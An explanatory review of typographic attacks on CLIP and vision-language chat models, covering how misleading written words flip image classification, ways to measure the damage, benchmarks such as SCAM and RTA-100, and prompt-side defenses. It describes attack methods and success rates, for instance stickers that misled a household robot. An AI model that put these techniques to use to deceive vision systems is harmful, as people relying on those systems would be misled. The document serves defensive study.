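# Prompts and learned prefixes that reduce the effect of written words on image recognition in vision-language models

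## How written words mislead image recognition, and what a prompt can change

Vision-language models are machine-learning systems that relate pictures to text, and a word written inside a picture can change their output. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) shows a photograph of a dog with a yellow tag that reads "mouse". CLIP, a model OpenAI announced in January 2021, classifies the dog as a mouse.

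Typographic interference occurs when words written in an image change a model's answer about the image's visual content. In a typographic attack, someone deliberately places a misleading word or phrase, called the attack word, in the picture. Ordinary writing such as shop signs, price tags and watermarks can also cause interference.

The remedies described here change only the text that the user supplies, meaning the captions for CLIP or the written request for a chat model. They don't change the image or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Rewording a caption can help even though the trouble is in the image, because CLIP's answer depends on the captions as much as on the image.

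### How CLIP classifies a picture

CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) and a text encoder that turns a caption into a vector of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two together on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched pairs. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

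Nothing in this training fixes a list of classes. To classify a picture, the user writes down the candidate class names and puts each into a class-name template, a caption with a slot for the name, such as "a photo of a ___". The text encoder turns every caption into a vector, and CLIP picks the caption whose vector is most similar to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because it needs no labelled examples from the task at hand. A function called the softmax converts the similarities into probabilities:

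$$p(y=i \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{x})/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(\cos(\mathbf{w}_j, \mathbf{x})/\tau)}$$

Here **x** is the picture's vector, **w**ᵢ is the vector of the caption for class *i*, and *n* is the number of classes. The temperature τ is a positive number that CLIP learned in training. A smaller τ makes slight differences in cosine matter more. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100, so τ cannot fall below 0.01. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives CLIP's score as 100 times the cosine, which is equivalent to τ = 0.01.

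An invented example with two classes shows how little it takes to flip the answer. Suppose the untagged dog has a cosine of 0.26 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.24 with "a photo of a mouse". Dividing by 0.01 gives scores of 26 and 24, and the softmax gives "dog" about 88%. Now the tag goes on, and the cosines become 0.25 for "dog" and 0.27 for "mouse". The scores are 25 and 27, and the probability of "mouse" is

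$$\frac{e^{27}}{e^{25}+e^{27}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88.$$

Neither cosine changed by more than 0.03, but the odds depend only on the gap between them, and each 0.01 increase in the gap multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.7.

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) measured the cosine similarity between web images and their captions. For images containing text, it averaged 0.336. Painting over all the detected text lowered the average to 0.297, while painting over text-shaped areas borrowed from other images lowered it only to 0.326, so the writing itself accounted for roughly 0.03. At a temperature of 0.01, that is enough to change the odds between two captions about seventeenfold. In those images the writing mostly raised the score of the right caption, because web captions often repeat the words in the picture, but an attack word raises the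 score of a wrong caption in the same way.

### How the effect came to light

Goh, Olah and colleagues reported the effect in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* in March 2021, two months after OpenAI announced CLIP. The article's credits say that Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. The group was studying individual units inside the image encoder and found many that respond to one subject in several forms. According to OpenAI's summary, one unit responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

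If the same unit responds to a picture of an object and to the object's written name, the name should be able to substitute for the object. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* tested this by sticking wrong labels on common objects. In one picture, published by The Decoder, an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note was classified as an iPod. The researchers then automated the test by overlaying a word eight times on each photograph. For one picture of a chihuahua, the top answer changed from "Chihuahua" at 17.5% to "pizza" at 83.7% when "pizza" was written over it. The most successful attacks changed the top answer to the intended wrong class 97% of the time while altering around 7% of the pixels.

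Lin and colleagues investigated why CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with captions, also learns to read. They studied LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images used to train several later versions of CLIP. More than half of the images contain text, and in about 60% of those the caption repeats at least one of the words, so spotting words is an easy way to find the right caption. When they trained new CLIP models on the pairs where caption and writing overlap most, the models became good at spotting text but lost most of their ability to recognise objects. The explanation is convincing for models trained on LAION-2B. It is an inference for OpenAI's original CLIP, because OpenAI used a different collection and the makers of LAION-2B had used that same CLIP to choose which pairs to keep.

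### How a chat model differs

A chat model takes an image and a written request and answers in text. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design, in which a pretrained vision encoder, often CLIP's, extracts features from the image, and a language model works from those features and the user's words. In LLaVA, an open chat model used in many experiments in this field, a small connecting layer converts the encoder's output into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then writes its answer piece by piece, basing each piece on the image, the request and what it has already written.

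So a chat model can use more information than CLIP's classifier can. CLIP reduces the image to a single vector before making any comparison. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* that chat models often keep a separate vector for every patch of the image. A chat model can also follow an instruction, such as to ignore labels. Unlike CLIP's classifier, it can first write a description and then use it to answer.

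Chat models are still vulnerable, and their image encoder seems a likely cause. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026), in *SCAM*, photographed objects next to handwritten sticky notes and tested many models, including several LLaVA models that all use the same OpenAI encoder. The notes lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points in the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but by only 14 in the 34-billion version. A stronger language model apparently makes up for some of the encoder's errors. But larger models are not always more robust, since a 90-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than the 34-billion LLaVA. The encoder's role is also uncertain, because when the researchers gave LLaVA an encoder that had ranked as safer, they saw no clear gain in robustness, and overall performance dropped.

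In *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026), the meaning of the attack word affected two chat models much more than its presence as a distracting mark. The experiment used 600 attacked images with questions and altered only the region containing the word. The models answered 57% of the questions correctly on the original attacked images. Blurring, rotating, shrinking or fading the word, or changing its font, raised accuracy to 65%. Changes that removed or altered its meaning, such as scrambling the letters, substituting a neutral word or deleting the text, raised accuracy to 87%, close to the 89% on clean images.

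### Where a remedy can act

One can intervene in the text, in the model or in the image.

Several methods alter the model's weights, output or computation, so they require access to its internals. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, found that the image encoder matches pictures of words with pictures of the scenes those words describe, and they learned a projection of its output that separates spelling from visual content. Another method, PAINT, trains the encoder further on attacked images and then blends the new weights with the old. A newer approach keeps the stored weights and changes the computation while the model runs. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, traced the reading of text to particular attention heads, the components that select which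 parts of the image feed into the final vector. Shifting those heads' attention away from the image patches improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by up to 1%.

Some methods change the image itself. The QuISE method of Lu and colleagues finds writing that might affect the answer and replaces it with words unrelated to the question or the scene. *CLIP in Mirror* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives CLIP both the picture and its mirror image, which garbles the writing but leaves objects recognizable, and uses the difference between the two to filter out the writing.

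The remaining option is to change the text prompt, which can be done in three ways. A user of CLIP can rewrite the class-name template so that the captions describe the picture more accurately, for instance by mentioning that it has a word written on it. Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix (DP) inserts one trained word vector before the class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog", to make the caption less sensitive to written text. A user of a chat model can add an instruction to ignore text in the image, to describe the image before answering (a describe-first prompt), or to look for suspicious text or logos before answering (an inspect-first prompt).

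These methods are appealing in practice mostly because they require little access to the model. Anyone who can send a chat model a question can send it a longer one, even if the model runs on a company's servers and outsiders can't access its weights. DP requires more access, since the user must be able to feed a custom vector into CLIP's text encoder. But Azuma and Matsui note that DP lets people keep using image vectors they have already computed and stored, while changing the image encoder would require recomputing them all, even for a large collection.

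### What the text cannot reach

None of the three remedies can undo the attack word's effect on the image vector, because CLIP's image encoder receives only the picture and produces the same vector whatever the captions are. Wang and colleagues measured this effect without using captions. Across ten ordinary datasets, the vectors of a picture and its mirror image had an average cosine of 0.98, which fell to 0.82 after the researchers added a wrong class name to the pictures. Early attacks also succeeded without captions. Some of the highest success rates in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* came from attacks on linear probes, which are classifiers trained directly on the image encoder's features. Writing "trash" on pictures made one such probe label them "waste container" 95.4% of the time.

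The captions control the comparison. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a generator of classifiers: each caption vector serves as the weights for one class, so new captions make a new classifier for the same image vectors. In the invented example, the dog image had a cosine of 0.25 with "dog" and 0.27 with "mouse". If different captions gave 0.24 for "dog" and 0.22 for "mouse", both cosines would be lower, but the probability of "dog" would return to 88% with the image vector unchanged.

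This can work only if the vector still carries enough information about the dog. There is reason to think it often does. The projection that Materzyńska and colleagues learned could hardly separate spelling from visual content if one had wiped out the other. Cheng and colleagues found that CLIP could tell object from word once the captions described both, such as a dog with a particular word written on it. They blame the plain captions rather than the encoder, but that goes too far, given how well the attacks worked on classifiers with no captions. They also report, based on Grad-CAM heat maps, that richer captions redirect the encoder's attention. But each map marks the regions that matter to one caption's score, so a new caption produces a new map even though the encoder processes the image in the same way.

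Chat models like LLaVA are similar. The request can change which of the encoder's patch vectors the language model relies on and what the model writes before it answers, but it can't change the vectors themselves. If the model describes the image first, that description draws on the same vectors as the answer, so the word on the tag can appear there too.

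## Measuring the interference and the recovery

Testing whether a defensive prompt helps requires three accuracy figures for the same objects. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on pictures without the attack word, attacked accuracy is the share on pictures with the word, and defended accuracy is the share on pictures with the word when the defensive prompt is used. A fourth figure, clean accuracy with the defensive prompt, measures any harm the prompt does when there is no attack.

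### The procedure

The tester first pairs each attacked picture with a clean one that is identical except for the written word. If the clean pictures showed other objects, or the same objects in better light, the difference in accuracy would also reflect those changes.

The next step is to choose the candidate answers. For an image of a clock beside a note reading "taxi", Westerhoff and colleagues ask a chat model what the image depicts, offer "clock" and "taxi" as options (a) and (b), and tell it to reply with only the letter. For CLIP, they compare the image vector with one vector for "clock" and one for "taxi", each averaged over 32 class-name templates.

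With a chat model, the tester then shuffles the options randomly. If the object were always option (a), a model that always replied "(a)" would score 100%, but with shuffling it scores about 50%. CLIP needs no shuffling because it scores each caption separately.

Chat models' replies also need parsing. Westerhoff and colleagues' program accepts several spellings of the letter, as well as the name, and fewer than 1% of replies fit none of them. The tester has to decide in advance how to count such replies. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) counts them as failed attacks, which makes a model look robust when it gives no verdict. In a test of object recognition it seems better to count them as wrong, especially if the remedy makes the model write longer replies that are harder to parse.

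The tester computes the scores only after that. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Chen and Ghadiyaram, 2026) averages most of its results over three runs because a chat model can answer the same question differently each time. The procedure stays the same when the prompt changes, as when Westerhoff and colleagues added a sentence warning the model about typographic attacks.

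### The test sets

SCAM contains 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase written on it by hand. The photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 different attack words. Some of the phrases, such as "no left turn", are relevant to self-driving cars. Nine people took the photographs with different smartphones in homes, shops and traffic settings.

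Westerhoff and colleagues made two edited versions of every photograph. For the clean version, they painted over the writing in the note's own colour. The blank note stays in the picture, so a difference in accuracy comes from the writing rather than the note itself. For the synthetic version, they used software to put the same word back on the note in a standard typeface and the colour of the original ink.

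They conclude that synthetic attacks are a reliable proxy for real ones. This is roughly right for predicting which pictures fool a model, but the size of the effect differs. Among CLIP-type models with clean accuracy above 90%, the handwritten and synthetic words had the same outcome on about 85% of the pictures. Across 99 CLIP-type models, handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average and synthetic text by 36. Chat models showed no consistent difference between the two.

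Azuma and Matsui made RTA-100 to test Defense-Prefix. It contains 1,000 photographs of 100 kinds of object. Each object has a tag naming another object in the set, such as a frisbee with a tag reading "pen". They chose the tag colour, pen colour and lettering style at random, and took the pictures from 10 centimetres to 2 metres away.

Two older sets of real attack images are much smaller. The one published with PAINT has 110 photographs, 89 objects and 87 attack words. Westerhoff and colleagues count 180 photographs, 20 objects and 8 attack words in the set by Materzyńska and colleagues, while Azuma and Matsui count 171 photographs and 19 categories. Scores from small sets are imprecise. When accuracy is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 110 photographs and about 3 with 1,000.

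Lu and colleagues also use two larger sets of attacks on chat models. SceneTAP has 1,572 attacked image-question pairs, with misleading text planned to fit naturally into the scene. SELF has 4,662 pairs, for which a chat model wrote the misleading text.

A model that ignored all writing would do very well on a test that asks only about objects. In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests encourage models to ignore text, although many real tasks require them to recognise objects and read text together. Their benchmark, RIO-Bench, tests both abilities.

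### Two candidates or a full class list

When the only candidates are the correct label and the attack word, random guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the only possible mistake is choosing the attack word. A full class list also allows mistakes unrelated to the written word. For example, CLIP might mistake a mug with a note reading "pen" for a bowl. This counts as an error on the full list, even though the note didn't cause it. CLIP may well get the same image right if the only candidates are "mug" and "pen".

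Azuma and Matsui use full lists of candidates. For the real attack images, the list contains every object name and every tag label in the set. For their synthetic tests, they added words to pictures from ten ordinary datasets, including ones for aircraft models and flower species that are hard to tell apart even without an attack. OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the CLIP model they tested, averaged 61.55% on the clean pictures from those datasets, compared with 96.47% on SCAM's clean pictures, where it had only two candidates. Its accuracy under attack in the two tests is therefore a poor guide to which attack is stronger.

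Two groups tested this model on the same real photographs. On RTA-100, Azuma and Matsui report 47.20% accuracy under attack with the full list of candidates, and Westerhoff and colleagues report 51.40% with two candidates. On the PAINT photographs, the figures are 50.00% and 52.73%. The differences are modest, presumably because the attack word is the most likely wrong answer on either list. The groups also used different class-name templates, so the number of candidates may not explain all of the difference.

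Reported accuracy can differ even for the same model on the same test set. Lu and colleagues' results imply that ViT-B/32 has an accuracy under attack of 66.3% on SCAM's handwritten notes, while Westerhoff and colleagues found 60.81%. On the synthetic notes, the figures are 42.9% and 33.59%. This nine-point difference is as large as the gain from some remedies, so accuracy with a defense means little without a baseline from the same experiment.

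### When the text hides the object

Researchers often use software to paste the word onto the picture, where it may cover part of the object. Azuma and Matsui cropped each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and placed a wrong class name at a random position, in a size between 20 and 40 points. They kept the whole word visible but allowed it to overlap the object. If a point equals a pixel, an eight-letter word in 40-point Courier, one of their three fonts, is about 190 pixels wide, which is most of the picture's width.

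*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) tested models on ImageNet photographs with a sticker showing a wrong class name in the middle, where the object is likely to be. The baseline models' accuracy fell to 48.31%. A drop measured this way combines the effect of the word's meaning with the effect of the sticker covering part of the image.

A control with irrelevant text can separate the effect of the words' meaning from the effect of adding any text. Lee and colleagues printed text near the top edge of pictures and asked models whether the pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. They counted an attack as successful if it reversed a correct verdict on the clean picture. Two random words, such as "piano basket", reversed 6.67% of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts on real photographs in one dataset. An instruction of the same length to answer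 "fake" reversed 32.51%, so most of the instruction's effect came from its meaning. Random words had a larger effect on Ivy-xDetector, a model trained specifically for this task, reversing 21.46% of its correct verdicts on AI-generated pictures.

SCAM largely avoids the problem, because the note lies beside the object and stays in the clean picture.

### Gap and recovered share

The gap is the loss of accuracy that the attack word causes under a given prompt, in percentage points:

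$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{attacked}}$$

The recovered share is the part of that loss that a remedy wins back:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{A_{\text{defended}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}$$

Here the clean and attacked accuracies are both measured with the original prompt, without the remedy. A share of 0 means the remedy recovered none of the lost accuracy, and 1 means it recovered all of it. The share is negative if the remedy lowers accuracy further.

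For Defense-Prefix, Azuma and Matsui report averages over the ten synthetic datasets of 61.55% clean, 34.59% attacked and 44.20% defended:

$$\frac{44.20 - 34.59}{61.55 - 34.59} = \frac{9.61}{26.96} \approx 0.36$$

The prefix thus recovered about 36% of the lost accuracy on average, but the share varied widely between datasets. It was 63% for Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, and 13% for EuroSAT, a collection of satellite pictures. On the real attack images, the prefix raised average accuracy by 17.70 points, from 46.82% to 64.52%. Azuma and Matsui don't give the clean accuracy for those sets, which is needed to calculate the share recovered.

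A smaller gap does not always mean that a remedy works, because the gap can also shrink when clean accuracy falls. Suppose a model recognises 90 of 100 objects without the attack word and 60 with it. With a new prompt, it recognises only 75 without the word and still 60 with it. The gap has halved from 30 points to 15, but the recovered share is correctly 0, because the model gets no more attacked pictures right than before.

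The same thing happens in practice with weak models. In the SCAM results, a ViT-B/32 model trained on a small collection of web images scored 72.70% on the clean photographs and 74.33% on the attacked ones. Its gap is slightly negative, but OpenAI's ViT-B/32 recognises the objects far better when there is no attack.

Defense-Prefix lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 61.55% to 60.91%. It reduced the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under typographic attack by 10.25 points, to 16.71. Of that reduction, 9.61 points came from higher accuracy under attack and 0.64 from lower clean accuracy.

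### Recovery rate and harm rate

A remedy may correct some answers and spoil others, and the recovered share shows only the net result. Lu and colleagues therefore follow each picture separately and report two rates:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{attack-caused errors that the remedy corrects}}{\text{all attack-caused errors}}$$

$$\text{harm rate} = \frac{\text{correct answers on attacked images that the remedy spoils}}{\text{all correct answers on attacked images}}$$

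An attack-caused error is a wrong answer on an attacked picture whose clean twin the model got right.

In the earlier example, the model identifies 90 of 100 objects correctly when the images are clean and 60 under attack. If the attack corrected no errors, it caused 30. If a remedy corrects 15 of those 30 errors but spoils 6 of the 60 correct answers, the recovery rate is 15/30, or 50%, and the harm rate is 6/60, or 10%. Defended accuracy is (60 + 15 − 6)/100, or 69%, so the recovered share is 9/30, or 30%.

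If the attack corrects no wrong answers, and the remedy corrects only errors that the attack caused, the three measures fit together as follows:

$$\text{recovered share} = \text{recovery rate} - \text{harm rate} \times \frac{A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}$$

In the example, this is 0.50 − 0.10 × 60/30 = 0.30. The last fraction grows as the gap shrinks, so a harm rate that hardly matters for a vulnerable model can cancel all the benefit for a robust one.

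### SCAM scores without a remedy

Westerhoff and colleagues measured these baseline accuracies, in per cent, with two candidate answers. The gap, in percentage points, is for the handwritten notes.

| Model | Clean | Handwritten note | Gap | Synthetic note |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.14 | 40.14 | 59.0 | 26.61 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 96.47 | 60.81 | 35.7 | 33.59 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 98.97 | 84.85 | 14.1 | 85.11 |
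| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31 | 91.13 | 8.2 | 90.28 |
| GPT-4o | 99.48 | 96.82 | 2.7 | 94.58 |

All five models recognise nearly every object when the note is blank. With writing on the note, ViT-L/14 falls below 50%, so it chooses the attack word more often than the object. OpenAI's models do worse than most comparable models. Training data has a large effect. Ten CLIP models with the same ViT-B/16 design but different training collections scored between 68.39% and 91.82% on the handwritten notes.

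The gap for GPT-4o is about 31 of the 1,162 photographs, so correcting three more or three fewer changes the recovered share by about 10 percentage points. By the formula above, a harm rate of 1% would lower the share by about 36 percentage points. For models this robust, the counts of corrected and spoiled answers are more informative than the share.

Scores for other chat models vary widely. With handwritten notes in the pictures, Lu and colleagues measured accuracies of 78.7% for InternVL3.5-8B, 89.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 92.9% for LLaVA-OneVision-8B and 99.1% for GPT-4.1-mini. But GPT-4.1-mini scored only 54.8% on the attacked pictures in SELF, so a model that resists handwritten notes can still be misled by other text.

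Larger labels reduce accuracy more. Westerhoff and colleagues measured the share of each picture covered by the note, and found that the average accuracy of 99 CLIP-type models fell as that share grew. Each photograph has only one note size, so the trend could partly reflect other differences between photographs, such as how close the camera was. But Cheng and colleagues also found that font size affects the success of an attack. Two test sets with labels of different sizes can therefore produce different gaps for the same model.

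### Models released in 2026

As of December 2026, no SCAM scores appear to have been published for models released this year. The closest evidence comes from related tests such as *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026), which asked GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to transcribe two overlaid texts rather than recognise objects, so the gap can't be calculated from the results.

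Chen and Ghadiyaram added misleading on-screen text to videos. On questions about what the video shows, the text lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3.7 Flash by 3.05 percentage points and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 1.53. These drops are about as small as GPT-4o's on SCAM. The same models did much worse on WorldSense, a harder multiple-choice test about sound and picture together. With the added text, Flash chose the attacker's option 56.72% of the time and Pro 41.01%, compared with about 10% for each without it.

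Lee and colleagues also found large effects when they asked models to tell real photographs from AI-generated pictures. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 97.92% of the real photographs correctly in one dataset. Printing a file path that suggested an AI-generated image reversed 97.39% of those correct verdicts and 79.51% of GPT-5.4's. Both models had missed more than half of the AI-generated pictures even without added text, which suggests that they had little visual evidence to weigh against the writing. An ordinary object in plain view provides much more evidence, so a prompt may recover only a few points of accuracy when a 2026 model just has to name the object.

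## Writing class-name templates for CLIP

Most people who use CLIP start with a class-name template such as "a photo of a ___". The extra words give context, because a class name alone can be ambiguous. A reader's comment in the Alignment Newsletter repeats two examples from CLIP's developers. "Crane" could mean a bird or a construction machine, and "boxer", a class in a collection of pet photographs, could mean a dog breed or an athlete.

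Some templates narrow the meaning further, such as Azuma and Matsui's "a photo of a ___, a type of pet" for pets and "a centered satellite photo of a ___" for satellite pictures. This context gives little protection when the attack word is itself a class name. If someone writes "pug" on a picture of a beagle, "a photo of a pug, a type of pet" still matches the writing. Even with these templates, the attack words lowered average accuracy on the ten synthetic datasets by about 27 points.

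### Averaging many templates

A common refinement is to write many captions for each class and average their vectors. Westerhoff and colleagues averaged 32 templates, including "a blurry photo of the ___", "a sculpture of a ___" and "graffiti of a ___". *Less is More* (2023) averaged the 80 templates published with CLIP and rescaled each average to length 1.

If class *i* has *K* captions with vectors **w**ᵢ₁ to **w**ᵢK, and **m**ᵢ is their average, the picture's cosine with that average is

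$$\cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{m}_i) = \frac{1}{\lVert \mathbf{m}_i \rVert} \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{w}_{ik})$$

The factor in front doesn't depend on the picture, so the score is the average of the separate cosines, rescaled. Averaging therefore reduces errors caused by phrasing, where one template happens to favour the wrong class and another doesn't. But every caption for "mouse" contains the word "mouse", so an attack tag reading "mouse" tends to raise all of their cosines, and therefore their average.

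Handwritten notes also lowered accuracy in the SCAM tests, by an average of 26 points across the 99 models, even with 32 templates per class. Westerhoff and colleagues didn't test a single template for comparison, so averaging may have helped a little. On the RTA-100 photographs, ViT-B/32 scored about 4 points higher with 32 templates and two candidate classes than with Azuma and Matsui's single template and full class list. A shorter list can't lower accuracy, so averaging added at most about 4 points, unless some other difference between the two experiments hid a larger gain.

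### Captions that mention the writing

None of these captions describes the attacked picture very well, and soon after the first reports of typographic attacks, Rohin Shah suggested in the Alignment Newsletter that this might be the real problem. CLIP has to complete "an image of ___" for an apple with a note reading "iPod", and no single class name covers both the apple and the note. Gwern Branwen replied by pointing to informal demonstrations in which better captions greatly reduced the effect.

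Cheng and colleagues tested the idea on 500 ImageNet photographs. They picked a wrong class at random for each photograph and printed its name on a copy. Then they compared two sets of captions. Set 1 had two:

- an image of [object]
- an image of [attack word]

Set 2 kept these and added two more:

- an image of [object] with a word [attack word] written on top of it
- an image of [attack word] with a word [attack word] written on top of it

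The results, in per cent, were as follows. The recovered share is calculated from the rounded accuracies.

| Model | Clean, Set 1 | Attacked, Set 1 | Clean, Set 2 | Defended, Set 2 | Recovered share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP-Base | 99 | 66 | 99 | 96 | 91 |
| CLIP-Large | 99 | 38 | 99 | 96 | 95 |

Cheng and colleagues describe the improvements as 30% and 58%, but these are percentage points. The improvement is very large, with no measurable loss of accuracy on clean pictures. With 500 pictures, the margin of error around 96% is about 2 points, so chance can't explain the improvement. The help from the captions limits the result, though, because Set 2 contained the exact attack word for each picture and only two possible objects.

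### Why naming both can work

In the earlier invented example, the picture of a dog with a "mouse" tag had a cosine of 0.25 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.27 with "a photo of a mouse". We can add a third caption, "a photo of a dog with the word 'mouse' written on it".

As a simplification, suppose that the third caption's vector points midway between the other two, and that those two have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. The picture's cosine with the third caption is then

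$$\frac{0.25 + 0.27}{\sqrt{2(1+0.5)}} = \frac{0.52}{1.732} \approx 0.30.$$

This is higher than for either plain caption, because the picture's vector reflects both the dog and the word. On these assumptions, the third caption beats "a photo of a mouse" as long as the picture's cosine with "a photo of a dog" is above about 0.20, whereas the plain dog caption would need more than 0.27. If the writing pushes the dog caption's cosine below about 0.20, the third caption fails too.

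The comparison also needs a fourth caption, "a photo of a mouse with the word 'mouse' written on it". Without it, only the dog would have a caption that mentions the tag, and a real mouse wearing a "mouse" tag might be classified as a dog. The extra phrase adds little to a mouse caption, which already mentions a mouse, but it adds the idea of a mouse to a dog caption. If the fourth cosine is 0.28 and the temperature is 0.01, the four scores are 25, 27, 30 and 28, and the softmax gives about 84% to the two dog captions together and 16% to the two mouse captions.

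### From the best caption to a class

With several captions per class, the user needs a rule for turning caption scores into an answer. The simplest is to label each caption with the object it describes and ignore the written word. If "a photo of a dog with the word 'mouse' written on it" has the highest cosine, the answer is "dog". In symbols, the score of class *i* is

$$s_i = \max_j \cos(\mathbf{w}_{ij}, \mathbf{x})$$

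where *j* runs over the plain caption and the captions with each possible written word. The user picks the class with the highest score.

Adding up the softmax probabilities of each class's captions, as in the example, usually gives the same answer and also gives a probability for each class. Every class then needs the same number of captions, or the classes with more captions get an advantage.

Averaging the vectors, as with ordinary templates, would be a mistake here because it would remove the benefit. In the example, the two dog captions have cosines of 0.25 and 0.30, and the two mouse captions have cosines of 0.27 and 0.28, so both pairs average 0.275 (ignoring the rescaling).

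In one illustration, Cheng and colleagues also included captions of the form "an image of the word ___", which don't name an object. If one of these scores highest, the user can treat it as a warning that the writing dominates the picture, but must still use the highest-scoring remaining caption to get a class.

All of this assumes that the system compares captions with each other, which some systems don't do. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) built a simulated household robot that looks for an object its user has named. A separate detector finds and labels objects, and CLIP overrides the detector's label whenever the cosine similarity between a crop and the wanted object's name passes a fixed threshold. Stickers bearing that name misled the robot in 67.8% of the 59 episodes they analysed, and in some of them it picked up and delivered the wrong object. A better caption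 for the wrong object wouldn't help, because the override depends only on the score for the wanted object's name. The designer would first have to replace the threshold with a comparison between captions.

### Is the image encoder sound?

Cheng and colleagues conclude from their experiment that "CLIP itself is not flawed" and that its image encoder extracts complete information.

They support this with six Grad-CAM heat maps of a picture of a cat with "Dog" printed on it. Captions containing "cat" highlighted the cat's face, and captions containing "dog" highlighted the printed word. When a caption described "the word" rather than "an image", the highlighting moved towards the printed word. The maps support the conclusion that the score for "cat" depends on the cat's face, so information about the face survives in the picture's vector despite the printed word. They can't show that captions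 guide the image encoder, because it never receives them.

Shah had suggested roughly this much, and the Set 2 scores support it. "Complete information" is a far stronger claim. Set 2 only required CLIP to distinguish the real object from one other randomly chosen class, such as a spaniel from a toaster. That takes much less visual detail than picking the spaniel out of 1,000 classes, many of them other dogs.

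*Less is More* describes one way to choose attack words for a harder test. For each ImageNet class, the researchers found the class that an OpenAI model most often confused it with, and wrote that name on the picture. If the model never confused the class with another, they used the class whose averaged caption vector was closest. With captions that mention the writing, the model would then have to distinguish two objects that look alike while the written word favours the wrong one. The result would probably be lower than the 96% from random pairs.

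There is also direct evidence that writing distorts the image vector. In an early version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues printed "church" on a photograph of a shopping mall and plotted its vector alongside those of 100 ordinary mall photographs, ordinary church photographs and blank pictures with only a word on them. The vector moved away from the other malls and towards the blank picture with "church" on it. This is a single photograph in a flattened plot, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

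In *Pixels still beat text* (2021), Stanislav Fort pasted handwritten stickers with the correct class name on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%, so the stickers corrected every picture that CLIP had misclassified without them.

Whether the encoder is flawed depends on the task. It reads text well, which helps it match web pictures to their captions. For recognising objects, however, it is a real weakness that a sticker can change the encoder's output this much. Captions can only work around this weakness, and Iranmanesh and Liu regard removing it completely as an open problem.

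### When the attack word is unknown

In practice, nobody supplies the attack word along with the picture. With *n* classes and *m* possible written words, a full set of captions has one plain caption per class and one for each pairing of class and word:

$$n \times (m + 1)$$

Set 2 had two classes and one known word, which makes four captions. With 1,000 classes, one known word would require 2,000 captions, and an unknown word that might be any of the class names would require 1,001,000.

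A million captions would be manageable. The text encoder needs to process them only once, and at 512 numbers per vector and four bytes per number, the vectors would take up about 2 gigabytes. Accuracy is the bigger worry, because every extra caption is another chance for a wrong one to score slightly higher than the right one, even on pictures with no writing.

The full set also contains reversed pairs, such as "a dog with the word 'mouse' written on it" and "a mouse with the word 'dog' written on it". The two captions use the same words but correspond to different answers, and under the midway simplification above they would have the same vector. CLIP can separate them only if its text encoder encodes which name refers to the object and which to the writing, and its image encoder makes the same distinction. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues doesn't show whether CLIP can do this, because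 neither set included the reversed caption.

Even a million captions wouldn't cover every attack. In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Noever (2021) wrote "beetle" on a picture of an apple. "Beetle" was not one of the available classes, and CLIP classified the picture as "bee". Few class lists would include "no left turn", from SCAM, either. A caption about an apple with the word "bee" on it might be close enough to match the "beetle" picture, since CLIP linked the two words, but one can't rely on finding such a close match for every word.

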